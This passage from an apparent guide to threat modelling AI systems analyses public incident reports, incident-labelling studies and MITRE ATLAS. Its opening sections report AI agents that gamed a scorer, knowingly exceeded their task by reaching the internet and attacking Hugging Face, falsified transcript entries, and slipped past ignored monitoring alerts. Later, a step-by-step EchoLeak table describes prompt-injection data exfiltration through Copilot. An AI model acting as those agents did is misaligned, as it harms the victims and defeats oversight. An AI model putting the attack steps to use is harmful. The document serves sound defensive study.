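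In July, the accepted explanation was that the agents had been looking for answers. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking" and was only completing a task. The August reports contradict most of this. According to METR, the agents worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of finding one another, and they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They continued because they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

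The two August explanations overlap. OpenAI's summary also describes agents that continued because of the scorer, days after they had the answer. In a shorter post with the same title as the METR report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, lists finding solutions among the less common reasons. The difference between the July and August accounts still affects how a team would design a test. A team that had read only the July account might have hidden the solutions better, but that would not have stopped agents that already had the answers. The August reports point to impossible tasks combined with very large amounts of reasoning, and OpenAI includes the lack of a "safe exit" from hard tasks among the causes. A team that had read these reports would limit effort and give agents an acceptable way to stop.

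The August reports also changed what an analyst should record about monitoring. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but its August technical report describes earlier signs. Around late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signs. An engineer relying on the July account would probably have recorded a monitor that detected the activity late. Based on the August account, the failed control was partly the handling of alerts, which a better detector would not have fixed.

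### The company has the logs and chooses what to publish

Only OpenAI could have provided most of this information. Hugging Face could reconstruct what happened on its own servers, but the agents' reasoning and messages were in OpenAI's records. OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and its report includes facts that reflect badly on the company. For example, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

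Forlini also points out that the exact prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents was left out. METR's report partly fills this gap by describing the instructions, which made clear that an agent should use only the intended weakness in its target and claimed that other approaches would fail. An analyst can therefore rule out an instruction to cheat but still can't examine the prompt's wording.

The outside investigation had limits that OpenAI helped to set:

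- OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out most of the earlier signs and the later compromise of its own systems.
- METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. OpenAI requested the one about whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. The effectiveness of its safeguards was outside the scope.
- OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, apart from the general terms of the work. METR states that, except where the report notes it, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.
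- METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

METR's investigators also write that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. To review so much material in six days, they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. They found that its analysis often reflected the viewpoint of the agents under review and could make their conduct look better than it was.

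Agents had deliberately falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. As far as METR could find, all of these entries were small and obvious tests. This is another reason to check a transcript against records that the agent could not change.

Hugging Face had interests too. In its July disclosure, it said that commercial models had refused to help analyse the attack, and it recommended that companies keep a capable model they can run on their own machines. The advice may well be sound, but Hugging Face hosts such models. OpenAI's July announcement similarly invites defenders to apply for access to its security models. In late July, according to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. This would give companies less control over what the public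 learns, provided they did not also set the questions.

### Dates, versions and reopening

A case summary should give the date of its latest source as well as the date of the event. The AI Incident Database nearly does this for the Kiro outage. Its editor notes that the event date, 15 December 2025, is approximate and that the record dates from 5 April 2026, and the page links to its own history. An analyst should also save a copy of each source's text, because the outlet and day may not be enough to identify it. On 20 February, one Reuters story opened with the Financial Times claim of at least two outages, while another opened with Amazon's confirmation of one.

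Publishers differ in how they handle corrections. OpenAI added dated updates above its July announcement and left the original below them. In the 28 July update, it explained that the "pre-release" model in the original was a research prototype it never meant to release. Hugging Face's 16 July disclosure still describes the model as unknown and has no notice of later developments. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach defends dated corrections like OpenAI's because they preserve the record of what an organisation knew at the time, which silent changes destroy. The July motive is worth keeping on record because it explains why a team that read about the breach early might have chosen the wrong remedy.

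Old versions help only if somebody revisits the threat model. Each entry based on a public case should name the source for each disputed point, what that source stands to gain, and what evidence would change the entry. When a fuller report appears, the engineer can start with the points that relied on the weaker account. For the Hugging Face breach, those points were the actor, the motive and the failed control. The list of affected systems mostly grew, so a team that had already protected the first few could keep that work and add to it.

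The approval entry is the one to reopen for Kiro. If Amazon published its post-mortem showing that the engineer had read and accepted the proposed deletion, a clearer warning might help. If somebody had turned off the approval request, making it compulsory for live systems would be the better remedy. The narrower role and the second approval would be worth having in either case.

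## What 499 press-reported incidents show, and what post-mortems add

Each incident so far gives an engineer one or two entries for a threat model, but single cases don't show which entries to work on first. Several research groups have tried to find out by labelling large numbers of incidents with their causes and counting the labels. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) did this for 499 publicly reported incidents and found that far more were caused by people misusing the technology than by faults in it. In post-mortems by engineers who investigated their own systems, however, most problems started where one part of a system passed data to another.

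### Two people and 499 incidents

Li and colleagues combined the AI Incident Database (AIID) with the AIAAIC repository and kept only incidents in which a generative system was at fault. They left out the OECD monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. For each incident they recorded the kind of output (text, image, audio, video or a mixture), up to two groups who suffered, up to two harms, and every "failure mode" that contributed. By this they mean any way that a system, its makers, its users or the institutions around it cause harm, which includes a fraudster's plan as well as a software fault.

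The researchers started from lists of harms and failures in earlier research and revised them as they read, ending with 41 harms and 14 failure modes. Two of them practised together on a random tenth of the incidents, then labelled the rest separately. They met periodically to discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. They don't state in their description of the method how often they disagreed.

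| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use 198; undisclosed or unwelcome use 80; improper use 23; contested use 7 |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination 56; failure to meet users' expectations 36; weakness against adversarial prompting 19; failed safety guardrails 13; lack of common sense 2 |
| Design | 112 | Problematic collection or use of data 86; poor training data 25; resource demands 3 |
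| Release | 9 | Use that the developer did not foresee 6; unclear limits of the model 3 |

The counts for the four stages add up to 540, more than the 499 incidents, because one incident can involve failures at more than one stage. For example, if a lawyer files a brief with court cases that a chatbot invented, the incident counts under development for the hallucination and under use for the lawyer's failure to check. The use-related share is therefore 301 of 499 incidents, or 60 per cent. The counts for individual failure modes add up to 557, apparently because an incident with two failures from the same stage counts only once in that stage's total.

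Deepfakes account for most of the malicious use. Fraudsters imitated company executives to obtain money, and others made false videos of politicians or pornographic images of people without their knowledge. The overall ranking would mislead a team that builds a text chatbot, because malicious use came first for every kind of output except text, where hallucination was prominent. The data are even less useful to a team that builds a coding agent. Li and colleagues first treated code as a separate kind of output, but they found only three code incidents and merged them with the 219 text cases.

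Most of the people harmed had not used the system, which suggests adding such people to a threat model's diagram. In the diagram of the invented shop's chatbot, every outside party sends data to the system or receives data from it. But Li and colleagues describe magazines that closed their online submissions because machine-written stories had overwhelmed the editors. A data flow diagram of the writing tool would not include those editors, since the stories reached them through the tool's users. An analyst can add such people by following each output past the first person who receives it.

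The harm labels need some caution because they mix harm that occurred with harm that the two authors assumed. If a report did not establish whether anyone had been hurt, they labelled the worst case they could imagine. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The report did not make clear whether this was the wrong decision, so they assumed that it was and that the owner had suffered badly. This rule lets them label every incident consistently. They also kept only the two most severe harms when an incident had more, so milder harms are undercounted.

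For an engineer, the larger limitation is that the labels do not identify what caused a failure. Li and colleagues compare their work with Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, a method in which engineers list the parts of a system or the steps of a process, ask how each can go wrong, and trace the effects. They write that, because they had only public data, they could not examine "the specific components, functions, or control actions of the system". The label "hallucination" therefore describes only the system's output. All three designs that fit the Air Canada case could produce the same false answer and receive the same label. Unlike GMF, the study also does not mark how certain each label is.

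### Why other counts disagree

An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds. Li and colleagues report that, in that study, most of the harm fell on the person using the system and most of it was not malicious. Their own study found the opposite on both points, although harms to people's autonomy ranked first in both. They attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems, and cite research on speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues, which also found that most harm fell on people who had not used the system.

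That explanation is plausible, since a voice-cloning tool is more useful to a fraudster than a faulty hiring program. But the two studies also used different labellers and categories, and either difference could account for part of the gap. To separate these effects, one team would have to label both kinds of incident using the same definitions. The choice of incidents also matters. A later paper, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), covers 1,524 reports of incidents in which AI systems performed occupational tasks. A collection limited to work is unlikely to contain many pornographic deepfakes, so malicious use would probably rank lower in it, regardless of how common such use is among AI incidents overall.

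CSET found a third pattern when it sorted a random sample of 200 AIID incidents by how the harm came about. Most arose from unintentional mechanisms, which are AI failures (involved in 89 incidents), failures of human oversight, and integration harm, in which a system works as its makers intended but causes harm in its setting. CSET's example of integration harm is a Starbucks scheduling program that cut costs by constantly changing employees' shifts. The intentional mechanisms are harm by design, misuse of a system built for something else, and attacks on an AI system. In 48 cases the analyst could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders did not know which model the system used. For those cases, nearly a quarter of the sample, a threat modeller can't tell whether to direct the remedy at the model's developer or at its users.

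According to a January 2026 TIME article, reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. Before 2023, self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often, but incidents linked to deepfake video have since outnumbered all three combined. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, which covers all of AIID, "malicious actors" is now the largest group, followed by system safety and failures.

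These categories classify different things, even where their names are similar. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) separates schemes that classify why an incident occurred from schemes that classify what harm it caused, and puts MIT's domain labels in the second group. "Malicious use" in Li and colleagues' study belongs to the first. Two analysts using different schemes could therefore agree on the facts of an incident and still count it under different categories.

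### How a failure reaches the press, or doesn't

Li and colleagues warn that their 499 incidents are probably not representative of the harm that generative AI causes. The general reason is reporting bias, which arises in several ways, each affecting a different part of the count.

Li and colleagues expect the press to cover deepfakes too much, and problems with data cleaning and safety guardrails too little. Journalists can report on a deepfake of a politician without help from the company that made the software, but they would need someone inside a company to tell them that its search index had gone out of date. CSET adds that coverage follows public debate, which would inflate the figures for misuse of generative AI in recent years.

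Language probably also affects which incidents are recorded. Someone who searches with English keywords will mostly find English pages, and AIID's editors have to read each source. A case covered only by a local newspaper, in a language no regular contributor reads, can easily go unrecorded. The OECD monitor draws on "reputable international news outlets", which may also leave out local stories. AIID does include some cases from non-English-speaking countries, such as those involving the South Korean shopping sites Naver and Coupang. But nobody knows how many are missing, and Li and colleagues do not discuss language among their limitations.

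A few individuals also strongly influence what AIID contains. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the database. Most submitters had contributed only one report, but a handful had contributed hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. If one of them set up a news alert for voice-cloning scams, the number of such scams in the database would rise even if the scams had not become more common.

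Slow harms are missing for another reason. AIID and AIAAIC both record single events, and AIAAIC's definition requires the event to be "sudden". CSET's examples of harms that rarely take the form of an incident include AI's energy use, students' overreliance on AI, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. Engineers face a smaller version of this problem when an assistant's answers get slightly worse every week, because there may never be a single event that a newspaper could report.

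Companies know about many failures that outsiders cannot see, and they usually have little reason to publish them. Li and colleagues point out that employees and students also hide their use of AI where it is forbidden. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, likewise found that developers and users report too little. AIID began marking official company responses in 2023, hoping to obtain technical details. By March 2025, Richards and colleagues found only 48 incidents with a response, and only 5.8 per cent of new incidents had one.

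Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Richards and colleagues found that many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and run the system drew few or no formal responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, led to the greatest demand for new laws. The technical explanation is therefore often missing when an identifiable company could provide it.

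Richards and colleagues accept that AIID has not given engineers the technical lessons McGregor hoped for. They suggest using it to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react to failures. They also cite an exception, in which another researcher, Macrae, used public documents to identify 24 sources of risk after a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time. He could do so because regulators had investigated the crash and published reports of the kind the other cases lack.

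### What companies tell investors

Compulsory disclosure might fill some of these gaps. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must publish the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these filings with incidents from AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. It found 1,901 incidents for which the company that supplied or used the system had filed reports both before and after the incident, and checked whether those reports mentioned the same type of risk.

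For half of the incidents, the filings did not mention that type of risk either before or after the incident. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk for 67 per cent of system failures (errors, malfunctions and attacks), but for only 2 per cent of social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. For example, filings by Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the type of risk involved when the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent.

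Newspapers choose stories that interest readers, while these filings contain risks that could cost investors money. The filings cover more system failures, but often without the technical detail an engineer would want. An incident and a filing only had to involve the same broad type of risk to count as a match, and almost half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, with no information about components or permissions. Only 1 per cent of the incidents led the company to revise its disclosure with details specific to the incident, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents.

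### 150 failures with documented causes

Engineers write about the causes of failures in post-mortems and in issue trackers, the public lists where software projects record faults. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 such accounts about compound AI systems, which combine several parts, such as a search program, a language model and tools the model can call. Of these accounts, 97 are public and come from 12 open-source projects, and 53 are anonymised reports from companies.

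Paul and Nandy included a failure only if it involved at least two interacting AI components, had a documented root cause, and either visibly affected users or set off an alert to the engineer on duty. They left out failures that began outside the system, such as a cloud provider's outage, unless the system's design had made them worse. They sorted each incident into one of five categories by where it began, so their category counts, unlike Li and colleagues', add up to the number of incidents.

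| Where the failure began | Incidents | Most frequent failure |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (finding documents for the model) | 38 | Search index out of date or out of step, 16 |
| Generation (writing the answer) | 31 | Hallucination after poor search results, 12 |
| Tools | 29 | One slow service holding up the rest, 10 |
| Orchestration (the code that decides which part acts next) | 28 | Endless retries or loops, 9 |
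| Integration (passing data between parts) | 24 | Data converted to the wrong type, 8 |

One of the retrieval cases shows how much a documented cause adds. A retrieval program uses a small model to turn each document and the user's question into lists of numbers, then looks for documents whose numbers are close to the question's. At one company, a scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a new model while the part that handled questions kept using the old one, so the two sets of numbers could no longer be meaningfully compared. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41, but the program still returned its usual number of documents. The language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant text for nine days, until a user complained.

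If that user had complained to a newspaper, the story would probably have been about a chatbot that hallucinates. The engineers instead identified the index, the scheduled job and a missing check between two parts, all of which an analyst can put on a diagram. The remedy is to stop passing documents to the model when their similarity score is too low, and to convert questions and documents with the same model.

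In 51 per cent of the 150 incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while its automatic health checks passed. The engineers took 4.2 days on average to notice these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for a crash. A library built from press reports would miss most silent failures for the same reason it misses slow harms.

Known causes also let researchers recreate a failure. Paul and Nandy built a test system with six parts and introduced one fault for each of their 23 failure modes, running every scenario 100 times with and without each safeguard. Quality checks between the parts caught 73 per cent of the silent failures, and strict rules on the types of data the parts could exchange prevented 92 per cent of integration failures. Paul and Nandy warn that these figures, which come from a single test system, may not hold elsewhere. Researchers could not run such an experiment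 from Li and colleagues' labels alone, because a label such as "hallucination" does not identify which fault to introduce.

A documented cause can still be wrong. In one integration failure, a threshold of 0.85 supposedly became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed from a Python program to a TypeScript one and back, so a test for exact equality failed and the system dropped 23 per cent of its results. But both languages normally store those two figures as the same 64-bit number, so the test should have passed. Unless one of the programs used an unusual format, something else probably caused the loss. Paul and Nandy do not identify the project or company, so readers can't check the original report.

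### Why the two profiles differ

Malicious use makes up 40 per cent of the press incidents but is not among the five categories of production failures, mainly because the two groups of researchers selected incidents differently. When a fraudster clones an executive's voice, the software works as designed, so there is no faulty connection between components and no root cause for an engineer to document. A mismatched search index has both, but journalists may never hear of it. An incident can enter both collections only if somebody complains in public and the system's engineers explain what went wrong.

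The two groups also use "hallucination" to mean different things. Li and colleagues count 56 hallucinations, about 11 per cent of their incidents. Paul and Nandy count 12, or 8 per cent, under "hallucination under noisy context". These percentages are not directly comparable, because Paul and Nandy leave out cases in which they traced a false answer back to the search program. They would count the incident with the mismatched index as a retrieval failure, while Li and colleagues would probably count it as a hallucination.

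Neither profile is a failure rate, because neither study has data on how often people used the systems. The choice of sources affects the production figures as well as the press figures. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that their public cases lean towards LangChain and LlamaIndex, two toolkits for building applications with language models. LlamaIndex is largely a toolkit for searching documents, so it is unsurprising that retrieval comes first. The private cases come from a few organisations. Requiring a documented cause also excludes every failure that engineers could not explain, and threat modellers may most need to know about those failures.

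Using both collections still leaves some gaps. Paul and Nandy do not cover organisational failures such as too few on-call engineers or missing emergency instructions. A press summary of the Hugging Face breach might report only that the AI escaped, and a technical classification might leave out the on-call staff's advice not to stop the test.

### Who assigned the labels

Researchers often check their labels by having two people work separately and calculating Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Paul and Nandy report a high kappa of 0.84, but they measured it after two rounds in which the researchers reconciled their differences. Independent readers with the same instructions might agree less.

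The effect of labelling is easier to see in a third collection because its creators published more details. In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) propose a scheme for governing AI agents and test it on 62 documented failures, of which 35 come from AIID, 26 from companies' post-mortems and researchers' disclosures, and one from the MIT repository. The scheme has four layers of control: the individual agent, the interaction between agents, human supervision, and operations such as deployment, monitoring and rollback.

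Language models did the first round of labelling. Telukunta and colleagues gave the same model two differently worded versions of the instructions and obtained a kappa of 0.83. They note that this tests the instructions more than the labels, since a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes. When they gave one of the two versions to another company's model, kappa fell to 0.643. The two models disagreed mainly about whether a system acted independently enough to count as an agent. After the first author settled the disagreements, 13 incidents were added and one of those was later removed, so labelling the same material with a second model increased the collection by about a quarter, from 50 to 62.

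The results depend on a rule that assigns each failure to the earliest layer that would have stopped it if that layer had worked properly. Under this rule, 52 of the 62 failures went to the individual agent. The Replit deletion would probably go there too, since an agent with narrower permissions could not have deleted live data. The lack of an enforced approval step and of a separate production database would then be secondary. Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that the rule pushes failures towards the first layer. They had expected a substantial share to belong to interaction between agents or to human supervision, but only nine did.

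They therefore rely on the secondary labels, and report that 51 of the 62 failures involved more than one layer. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because the two companies' models agreed on average on only about a sixth (0.173) of the secondary layers that either assigned to an incident. The claim that most agent failures involve several layers may well be right, and it fits the Replit case, but it depends heavily on how the first author resolved those disagreements.

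| Study | Who assigned the labels | Reported agreement | Rule that shapes the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two of the authors | Consensus after discussion | Several failure modes per incident; worst case assumed where harm is unclear |
| Paul and Nandy | Two researchers | 0.84 after two rounds of reconciliation | One category per incident; cause must be documented |
| Telukunta and colleagues | Language models, with the first author settling disagreements | 0.83 for one model used twice; 0.643 between two models | Earliest layer that could have stopped the failure |
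| Allmendinger and colleagues | One language model, with a second checking a tenth of the incidents | 0.92 with a human on 100 incidents | Incident and filing need only share a broad type of risk |

The 62 failures also include exploits that researchers demonstrated on products in use, which helps explain why attacks are so prominent. Kumar and colleagues, by contrast, label demonstrated exploits separately in their registry. Telukunta and colleagues' examples for the individual-agent layer are leaks and money transfers caused by prompt injection, and prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Weakness against adversarial prompting accounts for only 19 of Li and colleagues' 499 incidents (4 per cent).

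Of the 62 agent failures, 14 are from 2023 and 2024, 37 are from 2025, and 11 are from the first seven months of 2026. Li and colleagues published in 2025, so their three incidents with code are weak evidence of how often today's coding agents fail.

### How publication can reverse a ranking

Suppose that in one year, fraudsters in a country carry out 1,000 successful deepfake scams, and company chatbots give customers 20,000 costly wrong answers because of outdated search indexes. One scam in ten gets into a newspaper and from there into a case library. Wrong answers are less newsworthy and harder to notice, so only one in 500 gets into the library this way.

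| | Deepfake scams | Wrong answers from outdated indexes |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of a press report | 10% | 0.2% |
| Entries in the press library | 100 | 40 |
| Chance of a shared post-mortem | 0 | 0.1% |
| Entries in the post-mortem collection | 0 | 20 |

There is one scam for every 20 wrong answers, but a scam is 50 times as likely to be published, so scams look 50/20, or 2.5, times as common as wrong answers in the press library. The rarer of two failures will look more common there whenever the ratio of their publication chances is larger than the ratio of their actual numbers.

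In this example, the post-mortem collection correctly ranks wrong answers above scams, but only because it contains no scams, since nobody writes a post-mortem about software that worked as designed. On its own, it would suggest that scams never happen. Combining the two collections would still put scams first, with 100 scams and at most 60 wrong answers.

Even the true number of incidents would not show which failure is more likely on a given occasion, because that also depends on the number of occasions. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 attempted scams succeeded, and chatbots gave 20,000 wrong answers of this kind to 200 million questions. Wrong answers would be more common in total, but one scam attempt in ten would succeed, while only one answer in 10,000 would be wrong in this way. A bank deciding how to verify a telephone request for money needs these rates, while a regulator estimating how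 many people come to harm needs the totals.

Li and colleagues' study counts 198 incidents of malicious use and 56 of hallucination, a ratio of about 3.5. By the same arithmetic, if a harmful malicious use is more than about 3.5 times as likely to enter a case library as a harmful hallucination, the ranking reverses and harmful hallucinations are more common. Nobody has measured those chances, but a difference of that size is easy to believe when one kind of case involves a faked video of a celebrity and the other a customer who received the wrong refund rule.

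A larger gap between counts does not necessarily make a ranking more reliable. Malicious use outnumbers resource demands by 198 to 3, but harm from the energy and water that AI consumes builds up slowly and has almost no chance of appearing as a single event. An analyst using a ranking from a case library can try a range of plausible chances of publication for each type of incident and check whether the order stays the same. A team can avoid the problem for failures of its own system by checking a random sample of the system's output. If 3 of 1,000 sampled answers rely on a withdrawn document, the team can estimate the rate of this failure at about 0.3 per cent, with a wide margin of error, without waiting for a customer to complain.

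## MITRE ATLAS: case studies written as attack steps

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a library of attacks on AI systems that breaks each case into steps. Security engineers need to know the order of the steps because blocking one can stop all the later ones. Studies that label hundreds of incidents can show which kinds of failure reach the public, but the labels leave out the order of events.

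ATLAS follows the design of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, and both describe attacks as tactics and techniques. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it. A technique is a way of doing so, such as logging in with a stolen password. ATLAS lists the techniques in a matrix with one column for each tactic.

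According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry on a security training site, MITRE and Microsoft started the project in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML (machine learning) Threat Matrix and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. The website opened that June with 13 case studies. MITRE ATLAS (2021) also reports that 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK. This overlap makes sense because someone who wants to steal a company's model often has to break into its network first.

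The MITRE ATLAS (2026) data file of 27 May 2026 contains 16 tactics and 101 techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, reports 170 techniques and 57 case studies. Its technique count probably includes sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of a technique. Fifty-seven case studies are few compared with the 1,505 records that the AI Incident Database (AIID) held in June 2026. An ATLAS case study requires a known sequence of attacker actions, which most press reports don't provide.

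### What a case study contains

An ATLAS case study consists of a short summary, a label marking it as an incident or an exercise, an ordered list of steps, and references to published sources. Each step has a tactic and a technique. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) says the cases come from real attacks or realistic red-team exercises.

One of the real attacks is ShadowRay. Ray is software that spreads computing work across many machines, and one of its interfaces did not check who could start a job. Security scans did not cover the problem because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. For seven months, unknown attackers exploited the problem to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. Colter and colleagues put the cost to users at almost $1 billion but do not explain the estimate.

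*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon et al., 2025) summarises an eight-step exercise in which Microsoft's own teams attacked an AI service on Azure, the company's cloud platform. The teams read Microsoft's publications about its models, entered the internal network with valid accounts, found the training data and the model file, and copied both. They then used the copies to prepare inputs that would make the model fail, gained access to the live service, tried the inputs on it, and carried out the attack.

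The same format works for generative AI. The following table presents EchoLeak, the leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, roughly as an ATLAS case study might. The tactics come from ATLAS, but the choice of steps is illustrative and the techniques are described in plain words. Its label would be "exercise", because researchers built the attack, and its main reference would be Aim's technical report.

| Step | Tactic | Technique |
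|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reconnaissance | Work out how Copilot finds material and displays answers |
| 2 | Resource development | Write a long email that covers common office topics and contains instructions for the model |
| 3 | Initial access | Send the email to an employee |
| 4 | Execution | Wait for a question that brings the email into the model's input, where the model follows it |
| 5 | Collection | Have the model pick out private data from the same input |
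| 6 | Defence evasion | Write the image link in a form that the link filter misses |
| 7 | Exfiltration | Send the data out in the image's address, through an approved Teams service |

### What the steps leave out

Every case study uses the same names for techniques, so an engineer can easily go from one case to another. Since October 2021, each technique's page has shown example steps from the case studies (MITRE ATLAS, 2021). An engineer who notices that outsiders can add text to a document collection can look up prompt injection and see how attackers have used it to reach private data.

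An engineer can also check an attack against a diagram by identifying the component each step requires. If the invented shop's chatbot displayed only plain text, for example, it could not load the image in step 7, and the attacker would need another way to get the data out.

But the format has no fixed place for the layout of the victim's system. The earlier analysis of EchoLeak also gave a trust boundary and a failed or missing control for each step. An editor may mention these in the text of an ATLAS step, but a reader can't count on it. The step list shows what the attacker did, and the engineer has to work out what in the system allowed it.

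ATLAS also includes mitigations, but they apply to techniques in general. Colter and colleagues describe mitigations from the 2024 update such as guardrails, which limit what a model may output, and logs of access to models. Both are sensible, but neither would lead an engineer to the particular weakness in Copilot's list of approved sites.

ATLAS has no case studies of accidents, because every case study requires an attacker. The Replit deletion had none, so there would be no first step to record. A model's error enters ATLAS only when somebody finds a way to exploit it. For example, language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can look for a name that a model keeps inventing, publish a malicious package under it, and wait for programmers to install it. The 2024 update added one technique for discovering such hallucinations and another for publishing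 what they refer to. If the shop's chatbot invented a five-year warranty and a customer relied on it, the false output would be just as harmful to that customer, but ATLAS would have no entry for it.

### Sharing incidents in confidence

Companies seldom publish their own failures, so in 2024 MITRE set up the AI Incident Sharing initiative to let them share incidents privately. It developed the initiative with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. Anyone can submit an incident through a website. MITRE (2024) says it then considers the sender's organisation for membership of a trusted group that receives anonymised data about other organisations' incidents.

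The scheme covers accidents as well as attacks, so it is broader than the public case studies. Colter and colleagues based the reporting form on STIX, a standard format that security programs use to exchange threat information. They wanted reports to cover the AI components involved, the system and users affected, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. These details are much more useful for an architecture-level threat model than a newspaper's account of the harm.

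In return for reporting, members also receive other members' incidents. AIID offers companies no such exchange, which may be one reason so few respond to its records. MITRE modelled its approach partly on the aviation database it already operates, and the aviation industry also inspired AIID's founder.

But because the reports are confidential, a small company outside the group can't learn from them, and researchers can't check them. Anonymising a report may also remove the details an engineer most wants, because an unusual arrangement of components can identify its owner.

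Nobody outside the scheme can tell whether companies have shared a handful of incidents or several hundred. MITRE gave no figure at the launch. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) counts the techniques, mitigations and case studies that the wider project added to ATLAS, but not the shared incidents. The scheme could plausibly fill the gaps in public reporting, but there is no public evidence yet that it does.

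### Faster updates and a label for evidence

The public side of ATLAS has grown. Cunningham and Dotter report that the phase of work ending with the April 2026 update added more than 20 case studies, more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and more than 10 mitigations. The case study figure is consistent with other counts, as MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 33 in September 2025 and EC-Council later gave a total of 57. Much of the new material concerns AI agents. MITRE also moved to monthly releases.

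Users can now filter the matrix by a technique's maturity, which MITRE defines as the level of evidence behind its use. The lowest level, "feasible", means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, and "demonstrated" is a higher level. Cunningham and Dotter suggest that the filter will help users decide which threats to address first.

Knowing whether an attack has been used outside the laboratory is useful. But the level reflects what people have published about a technique, so it is subject to the same reporting bias as the case libraries. An attack could stay at a low level for years because criminals use it quietly, or rise quickly because it is well publicised, even if hardly anyone uses it. The level also doesn't show whether an attack is relevant to the reader's own system. An engineer can ignore a common attack that depends on a component the system lacks, but a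 merely feasible one may deserve attention if the diagram contains everything it needs.

MITRE has also begun to publish Rapid Response Reports on new incidents. The first may have come from an investigation described in a February 2026 post, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), although MITRE does not make the connection. The team examined incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can carry out tasks without continuous human supervision. They matched each incident to ATLAS techniques, drew the attack paths and identified "chokepoint techniques", which attackers rely on. Blocking a technique that several attack paths need stops all of them, and a count of incidents alone could not have revealed these shared techniques.

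Publishing case studies quickly is risky because early accounts can be wrong, as they were about the Hugging Face breach. Accounts of an attack's steps may change less than accounts of its motive, though, because the victim can often reconstruct the steps from its own records.

### Threats that ATLAS lacked

Foundjem and colleagues compared ATLAS with other public sources to find threats it had missed. They collected 93 cases: all 26 in ATLAS at the time, 12 from AIID and 55 from research papers. They also searched 854 software projects for known vulnerabilities.

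The researchers found the AIID cases by using a program to search the incidents for words such as "attack". The search returned 254 results from 2018 to 2024. Only 18 involved tactics or techniques from ATLAS or ATT&CK, and 12 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. For each, they recorded the attacker's goal, how much the attacker knew about the system, whether there was a specific target, and the order of the tactics.

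The search for research papers began with 14 well-known articles on attacks against machine learning. A language model expanded the search terms, and the new search found 4,820 articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o then extracted attack techniques, vulnerabilities and stages of development from a random sample of 300 of these, which produced the 55 cases.

The AIID cases show that incident reports usually contain little detail about the attack. For six of the 12, the attacker's knowledge of the system is unknown or not stated. One case has only one step, the final impact. Another fits poorly in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, because the fraudsters used AI to clone a company director's voice and steal $35 million from a bank.

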